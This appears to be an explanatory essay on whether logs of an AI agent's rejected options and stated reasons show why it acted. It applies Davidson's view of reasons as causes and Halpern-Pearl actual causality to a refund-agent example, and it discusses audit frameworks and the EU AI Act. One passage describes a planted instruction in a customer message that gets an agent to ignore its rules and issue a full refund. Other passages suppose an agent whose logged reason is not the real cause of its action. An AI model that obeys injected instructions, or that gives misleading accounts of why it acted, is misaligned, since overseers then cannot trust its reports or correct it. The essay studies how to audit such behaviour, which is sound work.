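# Do logs of the alternatives an AI agent considered explain why it acted?

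## What do these logs record, and what are they expected to show?

A log of alternatives records the options an AI agent considered before it acted, which ones it rejected and, usually, why. Companies keep these logs for auditors, for engineers who investigate failures, and for customers who want to know why they got one outcome rather than another. These readers tend to treat the log as an explanation of what caused the agent to act. It is harder than it looks to determine whether the log supports that causal explanation.

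An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can act over several steps instead of answering once. The model only produces text. The ordinary program code around it, called the scaffold, does everything else. The scaffold puts together a prompt (instructions, the customer's message, a list of available tools), sends it to the model and reads the output. That output may contain a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, such as "issue_refund, amount 80". If it does, the scaffold runs the matching software and adds the result to the text for the next round. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply or the scaffold stops it. Many models also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Some model providers hide this reasoning from their customers, so an agent's log may not include it.

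Take a support agent at an online shop. A customer asks for $80 back, the agent grants it, and the log holds this entry:

```
action:   issue_refund, amount $80
options:  refund               0.9   chosen
          store credit         0.6   rejected
          escalate to a human  0.4   rejected
reason:   "the amount is under the $100 limit"
```

The reason given in the entry does not fully explain the decision. If the $100 limit is the most the agent may give away without approval, it explains why no human had to step in, but not why the customer got cash, since $80 of store credit is also under $100. The scores are the only part of the entry that favours cash over credit, and the entry does not show where they came from.

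### Three ways to produce the same entry

In some agents, the scaffold makes the choice. It prompts the model for options with a score for each, runs code that picks the highest score, and writes the log entry from the same variables the code compared. A log made this way is a selection log. If it lists a refund at 0.9 and an alternative at 0.6, the scaffold chose the refund because its score was higher. The log doesn't show why the model gave the refund 0.9, and the quoted reason could be a rule that the scaffold checked or just a remark that the model attached to its proposal.

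In other agents, the model alone chooses the action. It is instructed to list options, scores and a reason before any tool call. It writes the list and then the call, which the scaffold runs. The result is a deliberation log. The model generated the scores 0.9 and 0.6 as text before calling the refund tool, and no code compared them. The scaffold would have run the same call even if the list had ranked store credit highest.

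A retrospective log is written even later. The agent issues the refund without listing any options. The next morning, a supervisor asks which options it weighed, and the model, given the transcript, writes the same options, scores and reason. Because this log was written after the refund, it cannot have caused the refund and can at best describe something that did.

| Kind of log | Who writes the alternatives | When | What the 0.9 is |
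|---|---|---|---|
| Selection log | The program that chose among them | At the moment of choice | The number that the program compared |
| Deliberation log | The model | Before the tool call | Text on the way to the call |
| Retrospective log | The model, when asked | After the action | Text about a finished action |

Any of the three could produce an identical printed entry, so a reader who does not know how the scaffold works cannot tell which one produced it.

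Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grade records in a similar way in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do. They call a link between two items in a trace "instrumented" if the running software emitted it, "inferred" if a person or a model judged it afterwards, and "declared" if the agent reported it about itself. They consider declared links the weakest. On this scheme, the comparison of scores in a selection log is instrumented, while deliberation logs and retrospective logs are both declared. They describe the chain of thought as "an artifact the model emitted, not an observation of the computation" behind the output. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions. They class links showing that one step shaped another as inferred, because establishing them requires rerunning the agent, removing the suspected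 step or doing some similar test.

The scheme puts text that the model writes before it acts in the same category as text that it writes afterwards, though only the earlier text can in principle cause the action.

### Who wants the rejected options, and what for

The most detailed request comes from FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial services. Its AI governance framework includes a control, *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, that directs firms to "document why specific tools were selected and why alternatives were rejected". The control sets out four tiers of logging. Tier 0 keeps almost nothing. Tier 1 keeps enough to reconstruct "what happened" but not "why it happened". Tier 2, which FINOS recommends for customer-facing decisions like the refund, adds reasoning that the model generates before each tool call, with confidence scores and an analysis of alternatives where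 feasible. Tier 3 adds decision trees and cryptographic protection against tampering.

FINOS moves from recording "what" in Tier 1 to recording "why" in Tier 2 by adding text that the model writes before the call. It prefers deliberation logs, which record a decision as it occurs, to retrospective logs, which reconstruct it later. It also warns that the reasoning may be incomplete where a provider hides it. None of this establishes that the added text gives the actual reason for the action. Tamper protection does not establish this either, because it only guards against later changes, and an entry that was wrong about the cause when it was written will still pass every integrity check.

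Under international guidance from July 2026 on managing the risks of agents, developers should likewise log inputs, tool calls and outputs, as well as reasoning traces, which include the plans the agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. A scaffold can record that the agent retrieved a document and that it then took some action. But influence is a causal relation rather than an event, so the scaffold can't record whether the document influenced the action.

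In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) start from how people hold each other to account. One party explains its conduct, another questions the explanation, and a judgement or a remedy follows. An agent that may face such questions has to record the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the observed results, and "the options considered and taken (with justifications)". In their invented earthquake scenario, a delivery robot arrives hours late because of an obstacle that was not on its map, and the operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot answers that a rule permits such requests only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator then lowers the threshold to one hour for every robot.

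That remedy works only if the rule is what held the robot back. The same is true of the refund. A manager who thinks $80 is too generous reads "the amount is under the $100 limit" and lowers the limit to $50. If the limit played no part in the decision, the agent may well keep granting $80 refunds.

Researchers who use agents want the rejected options for a different purpose, to see what they might try next. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers, all of whom had trouble reconstructing what their agents had decided and why. One had watched an agent drop promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. Their tool, Atlas, draws a long run as a tree whose branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with the recorded reasons. In a study with 14 users, the median rating for "decision transparency" was 6.0 out of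 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with an ordinary chat workspace that held the same transcript. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why.

The runs in that study contained an average of 22.2 deferred and 6.2 ruled-out options. The published prompts instruct the agent to "emit 2-3 Deferred lines" in the phase where it settles on a direction, unless only one path is plausible, so the number of alternatives partly reflects the prompt. The model might have weighed those paths anyway. Users rated how well they understood the agent, and their ratings could have been just as high if the recorded reasons had played no part in its choices.

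Some evidence suggests that people trust such records too much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, on how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. In one session, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the participant believed the log. In other cases, participants who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. A redesigned display, which spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn of "an illusion of accountability". The samples are small and the displays were not logs of alternatives,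 but a tidy list of rejected options seems likely to make a process look reasonable too.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. FINOS summarises the purposes as identifying situations of risk, supporting monitoring once the system is on the market, and letting the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation. This summary does not mention rejected options or reasons. FINOS holds that its Tier 3 satisfies the article and that Tier 1 falls short, but this is the foundation's own reading of a requirement to record events.

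The duty also does not bind anyone yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, changed the timetable. The obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of these uses. Handling refunds does not obviously fit any of them, so the obligations would probably not apply to the support agent, though they would apply to an agent that assessed loan applicants.

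Article 86 comes closer to requiring an explanation of why a decision was made. If a decision based on the output of an Annex III system significantly and adversely affects a person, that person can demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article is outside the chapter whose start date moved, but that chapter contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear what the right can deliver before December 2027. The article does not require a list of alternatives, but a system's "role" in a decision sounds like a causal notion, and an explanation based on a reason that played no role would be a poor answer to the request.

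### Having a reason and acting because of it

Long before anyone logged AI agents, philosophers debated whether explaining a person's action by giving a reason is a claim about what caused it. In the early 1960s, many were sure it was not, because they thought reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a later history of the debate, gives Donald Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. He did so in a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", now the opening essay of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

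Davidson holds that a reason combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that the action at hand is of that kind. If someone wants light and believes that flipping a switch will provide it, flipping the switch makes sense from their point of view. But a person can have a reason for an action and perform that action, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Davidson borrows the example of a driver approaching a turn who knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, and who then raises his arm. He had a reason to raise it, but this doesn't show that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been waving to a friend.

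Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern of rules and expectations. For example, raising an arm was signaling, or handing over money was repaying a debt. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but he argued that the pattern includes both the reason and the action and leaves open how the reason explains the action. The only account he could find of this connection was that the reason causes the action.

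An auditor could reasonably side with the opponents for some purposes. To check whether an $80 refund complied with the shop's policy, the auditor only has to compare the amount with the limit, whatever went on inside the agent. But the manager who wants to change what the agent does needs to know why it acted.

We can apply the distinction to language models without deciding whether they have wants and beliefs. It requires only that some facts available to the model make an action sensible, and that those facts may or may not have influenced the action. Wang and colleagues make much the same distinction from an engineering perspective, noting that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it.

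We therefore need to know whether the listed options and the stated reason were among the causes of this particular refund. Suppose that the customer had threatened to post a bad review, and that the model grants a refund of any amount to anyone who does so. The entry could still read exactly as printed above. The model would still have written those words, $80 would still be under $100, and the refund would still be within policy, but the limit would have played no part in the decision. Proving that the entry is authentic would not rule out this possibility. Ruling it out takes information that the entry lacks, such as what the agent would have done with a request for $130.

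We usually take people's word for why they acted. Davidson observed that we ordinarily know our own reasons without evidence, although we can be wrong about them. Speaks (2004), in course notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, finds that Davidson does little to explain how anyone could know a causal relation without evidence. A supervisor who accepts a retrospective log at face value trusts a model in the same way, and Davidson's paper gives no grounds for doing so.

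Davidson himself raised a further complication in a later essay. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Something similar would happen with the refund if a scaffold used a crude filter that approved a refund whenever the model's text contained the word "limit". The written reason would then cause the refund, but its content would be irrelevant, because "The amount is over the limit" would also trigger approval.

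## What makes one event an actual cause of another?

Davidson held that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. If he is right, we need an account of what makes one event cause another to judge whether the refund log explains what the agent did. Over the past 25 years, computer scientists and philosophers have developed a fairly precise account, which applies to AI agents as readily as to physical events such as forest fires.

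The account is about single events. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims of actual causality, which are about particular events, such as the claim that David's 30 years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year. The general claim can be true even if the claim about David is false, for instance if he also worked with asbestos and the asbestos made him ill. Likewise, the shop might find over thousands of requests that its agent grants far fewer refunds above $100 than below. The limit would then affect refunds in general, but this customer might still have got $80 because of a threat.

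Developers who debug agents ask what caused a particular event. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) opens with a support agent much like ours. A customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund, the agent obeys, and a developer with the full trace wants to know which step caused the bad outcome. When language models read the transcript and try to pick out the responsible step, their best accuracy on the Who&When benchmark is about 14%.

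Under the traditional but-for test, which courts still use, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. If the agent would have paid the refund even if the amount had been over the limit, then the amount being under the limit was not a but-for cause of the payment.

Some obvious causes also fail the but-for test. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Yet almost everyone says that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. Philosophers call this preemption, which means that one cause produces the outcome and cuts off a backup that would otherwise have produced it.

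Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2008, a later copy of a 2005 article), give two reasons not to repair the but-for test by describing the outcome more finely. The repair would make Suzy's throw a but-for cause because, without it, the bottle would not have shattered at exactly that moment. First, if heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May and lightning burns it down in June, the rain delayed the fire, but it seems wrong to say that it caused the forest to burn. Second, describing the timing more finely doesn't help with some effects of Suzy's throw. Joe could not drink his cocktail from that bottle on Tuesday night, and this would have been equally true if Billy had broken it.

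### Variables, equations and interventions

Halpern and Pearl's own repair describes a situation more exactly, using a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model fix the values of the exogenous variables. Each of the other variables, called endogenous, has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. A context is a particular setting of the exogenous variables. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables, and we can work them out one after another.

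The equals sign in these equations works as it does in a programming language. "X = Y + 1" assigns a value to X, so changing Y changes X, but changing X doesn't change Y. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others as they were. To set X to 5, for example, we replace the equation for X with "X = 5". This can change variables downstream of X, but not those upstream.

Here are two small models of the refund that share three variables. LIMIT is 1 if the amount is under $100, THREAT is 1 if the customer threatened a bad review, and REFUND is 1 if the agent pays.

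```
Model A:   REFUND = LIMIT
Model B:   REFUND = THREAT
```

Suppose that the customer asked for $80 and made a threat. Both models then give all three variables the value 1. Setting LIMIT to 0 removes the refund in Model A but not in Model B. A correct log of the three original values would be the same for both agents, because the models differ only in their equations.

This is a limit of the theory as well as of logs. *From Type to Token* (2026) points out that Halpern and Pearl's account takes the full model and the context as given, and offers no method for obtaining them. An investigator can use the account to work out what follows from Model A, but not to determine whether Model A or Model B applies to her case.

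Halpern and Pearl define causes using a model that already contains causal relations. They answer the objection that this is circular by saying they never meant to reduce causation to something else. The model's equations hold general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition combines this knowledge with the facts of one case to identify what caused a particular fire. The equations are deterministic, which is an awkward assumption for a language model that picks its words partly at random.

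### Halpern's definition

Halpern and Pearl published their first definition of an actual cause in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern's modification of 2015 is simpler than either, and recent work such as Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, builds on it. Take a model M, a context u and an outcome φ. The candidate cause is X = x, where X may be one variable or several. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

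- **AC1 (factuality).** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2 (dependence).** There is some other value x′, and some set W of other variables, such that φ fails to happen when we set X to x′ and hold every variable in W at the value it actually had. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where w stands for those actual values.
- **AC3 (minimality).** No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions by itself.

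AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

AC2 does most of the work. If W is empty, it is just the but-for test, so a single event that passes the but-for test is always an actual cause. Holding some variables fixed lets in further causes that a backup would otherwise hide. The set W that reveals the dependence is the witness. (Strictly, Halpern's witness also includes the values w and x′.)

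The 2001 and 2005 versions allow W to take values that it never had, such as Billy not throwing, and add a condition to keep too many events from counting as causes as a result. The 2005 version tightened that condition after Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which, under the 2001 version, loading a gun that nobody fired counted as a cause of a death by another gun.

We need five variables to apply the 2015 definition to Suzy and Billy. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH record whether their rocks hit the bottle while it is intact, and BS records whether the bottle shatters.

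```
ST = 1 if the context has Suzy throwing
BT = 1 if the context has Billy throwing
SH = 1 if ST = 1
BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0
BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1
```

The fourth equation encodes the fact that Suzy's rock gets there first, since Billy's rock can only hit an intact bottle if hers has not. In the context where both throw, the equations give these results:

| Case | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
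|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0, hold BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set BT to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows the but-for test failing. Suzy doesn't throw, but Billy's rock hits the bottle and shatters it anyway. In the third row, Suzy still doesn't throw, but we also hold BH at its actual value of 0, since Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and the bottle survives. So AC2 holds with BH as the witness. AC1 holds because Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, and AC3 holds because a single variable has no smaller part to test. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause of the bottle shattering.

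Billy's throw has no such witness. If we set BT to 0, the bottle survives only if SH is also 0. But SH was actually 1, so we can only hold it at 1 or leave it alone, and if we leave it alone, Suzy's throw makes it 1, so the bottle shatters either way.

Woydt and colleagues present the first procedure proven to find every actual cause in a model of this kind. In the bottle example, it finds two causes, Suzy's throw and her rock hitting the bottle. It can handle models of up to about 15 variables, though the computation can grow exponentially with the model's size. They also note that the counterfactual explanations common in explainable AI, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been higher", apply only the but-for test, so they miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same effect.

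In the third row of the table, Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and doesn't hit it, which I admit is a strange scenario.

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, concede that holding variables fixed can look ad hoc, and defend it with the example of a loan decision. Suppose that an applicant's gender affects the decision in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks people of that gender are. To find the effect through salary alone, we change the gender and keep the perceived reliability the same. In the bottle example, holding BH at 0 likewise blocks Billy's route so that we can see whether the effect came through Suzy's.

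### Parts of causes, and the choice of model

Suppose that lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and that either alone would have burned it down. Removing only one of them would not prevent the fire, whichever other variables are held at their actual values, so neither is a cause by itself under the 2015 definition. The two together are a cause, because removing both would prevent the fire, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

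Halpern remarks that what we call causes in ordinary speech are often parts of causes under the 2015 definition, and proves that every such part is a full cause under both older definitions. An investigator who asks whether the lightning caused the fire should therefore also check whether it was part of a cause. The 2015 definition also distinguishes two cases that the older ones do not. If the forest burns only when both the lightning and the match are present, each is a full cause under all three definitions. If either would be enough, each is only part of a cause under the 2015 definition but still a full cause under the older two.

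The forest fire also shows that the choice of variables affects which events count as causes. Suppose we model Suzy and Billy with only ST, BT and BS, and the equation "BS = 1 if ST = 1 or BT = 1". This model has the same form as the forest fire, so each throw is part of a cause and Suzy's has no special status. Halpern and Pearl conclude that to argue that one event rather than another was the cause, we need a variable whose value depends on which one it was. In a murder trial, this might be the side on which the bullet entered. If either the limit or the threat could have led to the refund, a log that records only the amount, the threat and the payment has no such variable.

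A reader could fairly suspect that adding SH and BH just writes the desired answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl take this suspicion seriously, and say that one alternative, in which BS has separate values for "shattered by Suzy" and "shattered by Billy", borders on cheating. Their better answer is a model that uses times instead of names. In it, something hits the bottle at a given moment if someone throws at that moment and the bottle is still intact, and the bottle is broken if it was already broken or something hits it. Suzy throws at the first moment and Billy at the second. Suzy's throw is still a cause and Billy's is not. The witness for her throw is that nothing hit the bottle at the second moment.

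But the modeller's choice of variables can still change which events count as causes. Halpern goes back to the fire that either lightning or a match would have started, and adds three variables for whether it came about through lightning alone, the match alone, or both. Lightning and the match then each become full causes. If we add only the variable for "the match alone", lightning is a full cause and the match is not even part of one, although the events themselves are the same. Halpern considers this a feature, since the variables we include express which differences we care about.

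The choice of variables also matters, because only endogenous variables can be causes. If oxygen is part of the background, it can't be a cause of the fire. Halpern and Pearl also imagine a patient who stays ill because a doctor forgot to treat him. Ninety-nine other doctors in the hospital didn't treat him either, and if the model has a variable for each of them, all their omissions are causes too.

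Halpern and Pearl call this dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it focuses the argument on which model better represents the world, as people already do in court. They have a point, but a court hears two sides, while a company explaining its own agent's conduct chooses the variables itself. Its claim that "the limit caused the refund" is therefore incomplete unless it also states the model it used.

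Halpern writes that there is no convincing way to argue that a definition of actual cause is the "right" one, and that the best hope is to show that it is useful. Researchers test definitions against examples and intuitions, and they keep finding counterexamples. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes Halpern and Pearl's proposals as still the most influential, but notes that some philosophers have given up the search for a single definition. Others want to add a condition. For example, Beckers, cited in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), requires a cause to be a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. But Halpern's three versions all accept any single event that passes the but-for test, so if the refund would have failed without the threat, an auditor doesn't need to choose between them.

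### Causes without equations

People who ask why an agent acted rarely have a set of equations for it, and Halpern and Pass show that the definition doesn't need one. They keep its central idea, that A is a cause of B if A passes the but-for test conditional on some other fact. Both A and B must be true, and there must be a true statement C such that, if A were false and C still true, B would be false. No logically weaker statement than A may also meet these conditions. Any framework that gives a meaning to "if A were false, B would be false" works, including the philosopher David Lewis's, which looks at the possible worlds most similar to ours. A and B can then be statements that equations handle badly, such as "either A₁ or A₂ happened" or a claim about what someone believes.

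The new definition's results depend on which statements may serve as C. If C may only be a list of variables with their actual values, such as "BH = 0", the definition agrees exactly with the 2015 one on structural causal models. Looser statements make it count too many things as causes, and with no restriction on C, everything becomes a cause of everything that happens. For example, "At least one of the two rocks did not hit" is true because Billy's didn't. But it would also be true if Suzy's rock had missed, so conditioning on it allows a world in which Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock misses and the bottle survives. Billy's throw then counts as a cause.

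The two definitions can also give different answers. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would disarm. He runs away and the bomb explodes. By the 2015 definition, his running away caused the explosion, because AC2 requires only that *some* alternative would have prevented the outcome, and entering the right code would have. Halpern and Pass can instead consider what Bob would have done had he stayed. If he didn't know the code, he would have typed a wrong one, so his running away didn't cause the explosion. They find this answer more reasonable, but if the code had only one digit and Bob could have guessed it, they think the 2015 definition's answer is better.

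The refund example has a version of this problem. If the variable is the amount in dollars instead of LIMIT, "the amount was $80" is a but-for cause of the refund for any agent that would refuse some other amount, even one that would refuse only a claim for $5 million. "The amount caused the refund" would be true of that agent, but a manager would learn almost nothing from it about a $100 limit.

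Halpern and Pass also allow backtracking, a kind of reasoning that interventions rule out. Backtracking changes the past to make a supposition true. For example, if Billy hadn't thrown, it would have been because the two children had stayed at home, and then the bottle would be intact. This reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause. People do reason this way, and it is easy to do so with an agent. We might think that if the model had not written "the amount is under the $100 limit", the amount would have been higher and the agent would have refused. But that is about the effect of the amount. To learn whether the sentence itself had any effect, we have to remove it and leave the amount at $80.

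### From cause to explanation

By Halpern's definition, the agent's call to the refund tool was a cause of the refund. Without the call there would have been no refund, just as the bottle would have survived if Suzy's rock had missed and Billy's had still not hit. *Causal Agent Replay* calls it "a category error" to blame this step, because the call only carried out an earlier decision, but Halpern's definition treats every link in the chain alike. The call is a cause but a poor explanation, because the developer already knew about it.

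In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) build this dependence on the asker into a definition. They represent what a person knows by the set of contexts she considers possible. An event explains an outcome for her if (1) she already knows that the outcome occurred, (2) the event was enough to cause the outcome in every context she considers possible in which the event happened, (3) no part of the event would have been enough by itself, and (4) she did not already know whether the event happened.

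Causes and explanations can differ. If a forest burns only because two arsonists each drop a match, each match is a cause. But for an investigator who doesn't know how many people were involved, only the two matches together are an explanation, because if she learned of just one arsonist, she would still have to look for the other. An event can also have causes but no explanation, either because the asker already knows everything relevant or because her variables don't cover the other relevant facts. Halpern and Pearl also grade partial explanations by how likely they are to hold. If Victoria comes back tanned from the Canary Islands and there is a 90% chance that it was sunny there, her trip is a partial explanation of her tan, with a goodness of 0.9.

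By this standard, the refund log's stated reason explains nothing to an auditor who has the request and the shop's policy, because she already knows that $80 is under $100. Halpern and Pearl also allow an explanation to include part of the causal model, as when someone who knows that a man worked with asbestos learns that asbestos causes lung cancer. The auditor needs information of this kind, namely whether REFUND depends on LIMIT.

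*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) argues that Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes some good explanations. Suppose a house burns down, and Bob knows that its roof was thatched and that there had been a drought, but not which of these can cause a fire. "Because the roof was thatched" seems an excellent answer, but the definition excludes it, both because Bob already knew about the roof and because, for all he knew, only the drought mattered. The definition also bans superfluous parts, which can be useful. If two housemates have both been drinking Bob's milk and he wants to make them stop, he needs both names, even though either one would account for the missing milk.

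Harding and colleagues keep only the requirement that the stated cause be an actual cause, and derive the rest from what a helpful speaker would say. The speaker picks the answer that will most help the listener make a decision, taking into account the effort of saying and understanding it, and the listener draws conclusions from her choice. They measure how good an explanation is by the reward the listener can expect after hearing it minus the reward he could expect from acting on his earlier beliefs, a difference that can be negative.

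Suppose thatch and drought were both needed for the fire, and Bob's own roof is thatched. Naming either cause rules out one of the four causal structures Bob considers possible, so the two answers are equally informative. Harding and colleagues consider thatch the better answer because it bears on whether Bob should replace his roof. The advantage is slight in their example. With the payoffs they assign, if Bob took either answer at face value and always chose the best option, he would replace the roof whichever answer he got, and would have done so without asking. The thatch answer helps only if Bob sometimes chooses wrongly, by making the better option more obvious.

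Their account fits the log better than the older one does. An auditor who already knows the amount and the limit can still learn something from "because the amount is under the $100 limit", namely that the agent's decision depended on the limit. A manager deciding whether to change the limit and a fraud team looking for customers who exploit threats may need different answers about the same refund, and both answers can be true. (Harding and colleagues assume that when two events would each have sufficed, both count as causes. To combine their account with Halpern's 2015 definition, we would have to accept parts of causes as well.)

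In their account, however, even a useful "because" statement is literally true only if it names an actual cause. If the agent paid because of the threat, the reason given in the log is false, even if it sounds reasonable.

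## When a program picks among listed options, are the rejected ones causes of the choice?

Halpern's definition of causation requires equations, which people investigating an AI agent rarely have. An agent whose scaffold makes the choice is an exception, because the code that turns the listed scores into a choice is such an equation. Anyone who can read the code can work out what the agent would have done with different scores, so this is the case where a log of alternatives should be most likely to identify causes.

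Several kinds of program pick among listed options. Some scaffolds ask a language model for a few proposals, get a score for each and carry out one of them. Others take a majority vote among repeated answers, which raises a separate problem when the winner gets more votes than it needed. Planners calculate the expected value of each possible action and take the best. Belief-desire-intention agents, an older design that works without a language model, store explicit beliefs and goals and choose from a library of plans that a programmer wrote.

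### One entry, three selection rules

Suppose that the support agent's scaffold chose the refund, and treat each of the three scores in the entry (refund 0.9, store credit 0.6, escalate 0.4) as a variable. Any of these rules would have picked the refund:

```
Rule 1:  take the option with the highest score
Rule 2:  take the first option that scores at least 0.5,
         checking refund, then store credit, then escalate
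Rule 3:  the same as rule 2, but checking escalate,
         then refund, then store credit
```

Under rule 1, if we raise store credit's score from 0.6 to 0.95 and leave the other scores alone, the customer gets store credit instead of a refund, so store credit's low score is a but-for cause of the refund. By the same reasoning, escalation's low score is one too. Both therefore count as causes under all three versions of Halpern's definition.

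Under rule 2, the scaffold checks the refund's score, finds 0.9 and stops. It never reads the other two scores, so changing them would have made no difference, whatever else we hold fixed. They aren't parts of a larger cause either. Lowering both the refund's and store credit's scores would change the choice, but lowering the refund's score alone would be enough, so the minimality condition excludes store credit's score from the cause.

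Under rule 3, the scaffold checks escalation first and moves on because its score of 0.4 is too low. A score of 0.5 would have sent the case to a human, so escalation's low score is a but-for cause of the refund. The scaffold never reaches store credit, so that option's score has no effect on the choice.

| Rule | Refund's 0.9 | Store credit's 0.6 | Escalation's 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Highest score | Cause | Cause | Cause |
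| 2. First to reach 0.5, refund first | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| 3. First to reach 0.5, escalate first | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |

The log entry is the same in all three cases. So a log that omits the selection rule doesn't show which rejected options, if any, affected the choice, even when every number in it is correct. The rule matters to a manager who wants more of these cases to reach a human. Under rule 3, adding 0.1 to escalation's score would be enough. Rule 1 would require adding more than 0.5, and under rule 2 no increase would help.

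A diagram of what depends on what wouldn't settle whether a rejected option was a cause of the choice. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) makes this point with a forest fire. A diagram with one arrow from the lightning to the fire and another from the match to the fire looks the same whether either was enough or the fire needed both. The three selection rules also share a diagram, with an arrow from each score to the choice. Rule 2 has an arrow from store credit's score because that score matters when the refund scores below 0.5, even though it didn't matter on this occasion.

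Someone with thousands of log entries could eliminate some of the candidate rules, but reading the code is easier. For example, if an entry shows that the scaffold chose a refund at 0.6 over store credit at 0.8, it isn't using rule 1.

An option's score can affect the choice even when its presence on the list does not. If we delete store credit and keep the other scores, the refund wins under all three rules. So under rule 1, the agent chose the refund partly because store credit scored low, but not because it considered store credit. This could change if the model scores all the options together, because removing one might then alter the other scores, and we couldn't tell that from the selection code.

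### Does the highest-score rule name too many causes?

If the scaffold had listed 20 options, rule 1 would make all 19 losing scores causes of the refund. One losing option might be "send the customer a bicycle", with a score of 0.01. The customer would have got a bicycle if that option had scored 0.95, but nobody would mention this when asked why she got $80. Halpern and Pearl's example of the untreated patient raises the same problem, because 99 other doctors also failed to treat the patient.

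Halpern and Hitchcock answer by considering what is normal. In their example, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and the flowers die. The flowers would have survived if the weather had been different or if the neighbour had watered them. Some philosophers nevertheless count the weather as a cause but not the neighbour's inaction, while others disagree. The equations can't explain either opinion, because the weather and the neighbour play the same part in them.

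Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank possible situations from more to less normal. "Normal" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen under a law, a moral rule or a company's policy. In the strict version of their account, an event is a cause only if the alternative situation that shows its effect is at least as normal as what actually happened. The graded version ranks causes by the most normal alternative situation that shows each one's effect, and people usually call the highest-ranked one "the" cause. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to say that an action caused an outcome if the action violated a policy.

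Suppose the model usually gives store credit about 0.95 for complaints like this one, and almost never gives escalation more than 0.5 when so little money is at stake. It would then have been more normal for store credit to get 0.95 than to score as it did, so store credit's low score is a good explanation of why the agent paid cash. A score of 0.95 for escalation would have been less normal than what happened, so the strict version excludes escalation, as well as the bicycle.

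This requires knowing what scores the options usually get, which a single entry doesn't show. The two senses of "normal" can also conflict. For example, the shop's policy might be to offer store credit first, but the model nearly always scores it low. A high score would then be normal under the policy but statistically abnormal. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), an earlier version of the proposal, put all situations on one scale, which would force an answer. Halpern and Hitchcock allow two situations to be incomparable. If these two are, store credit's low score fails the strict test unless someone decides which norm takes priority.

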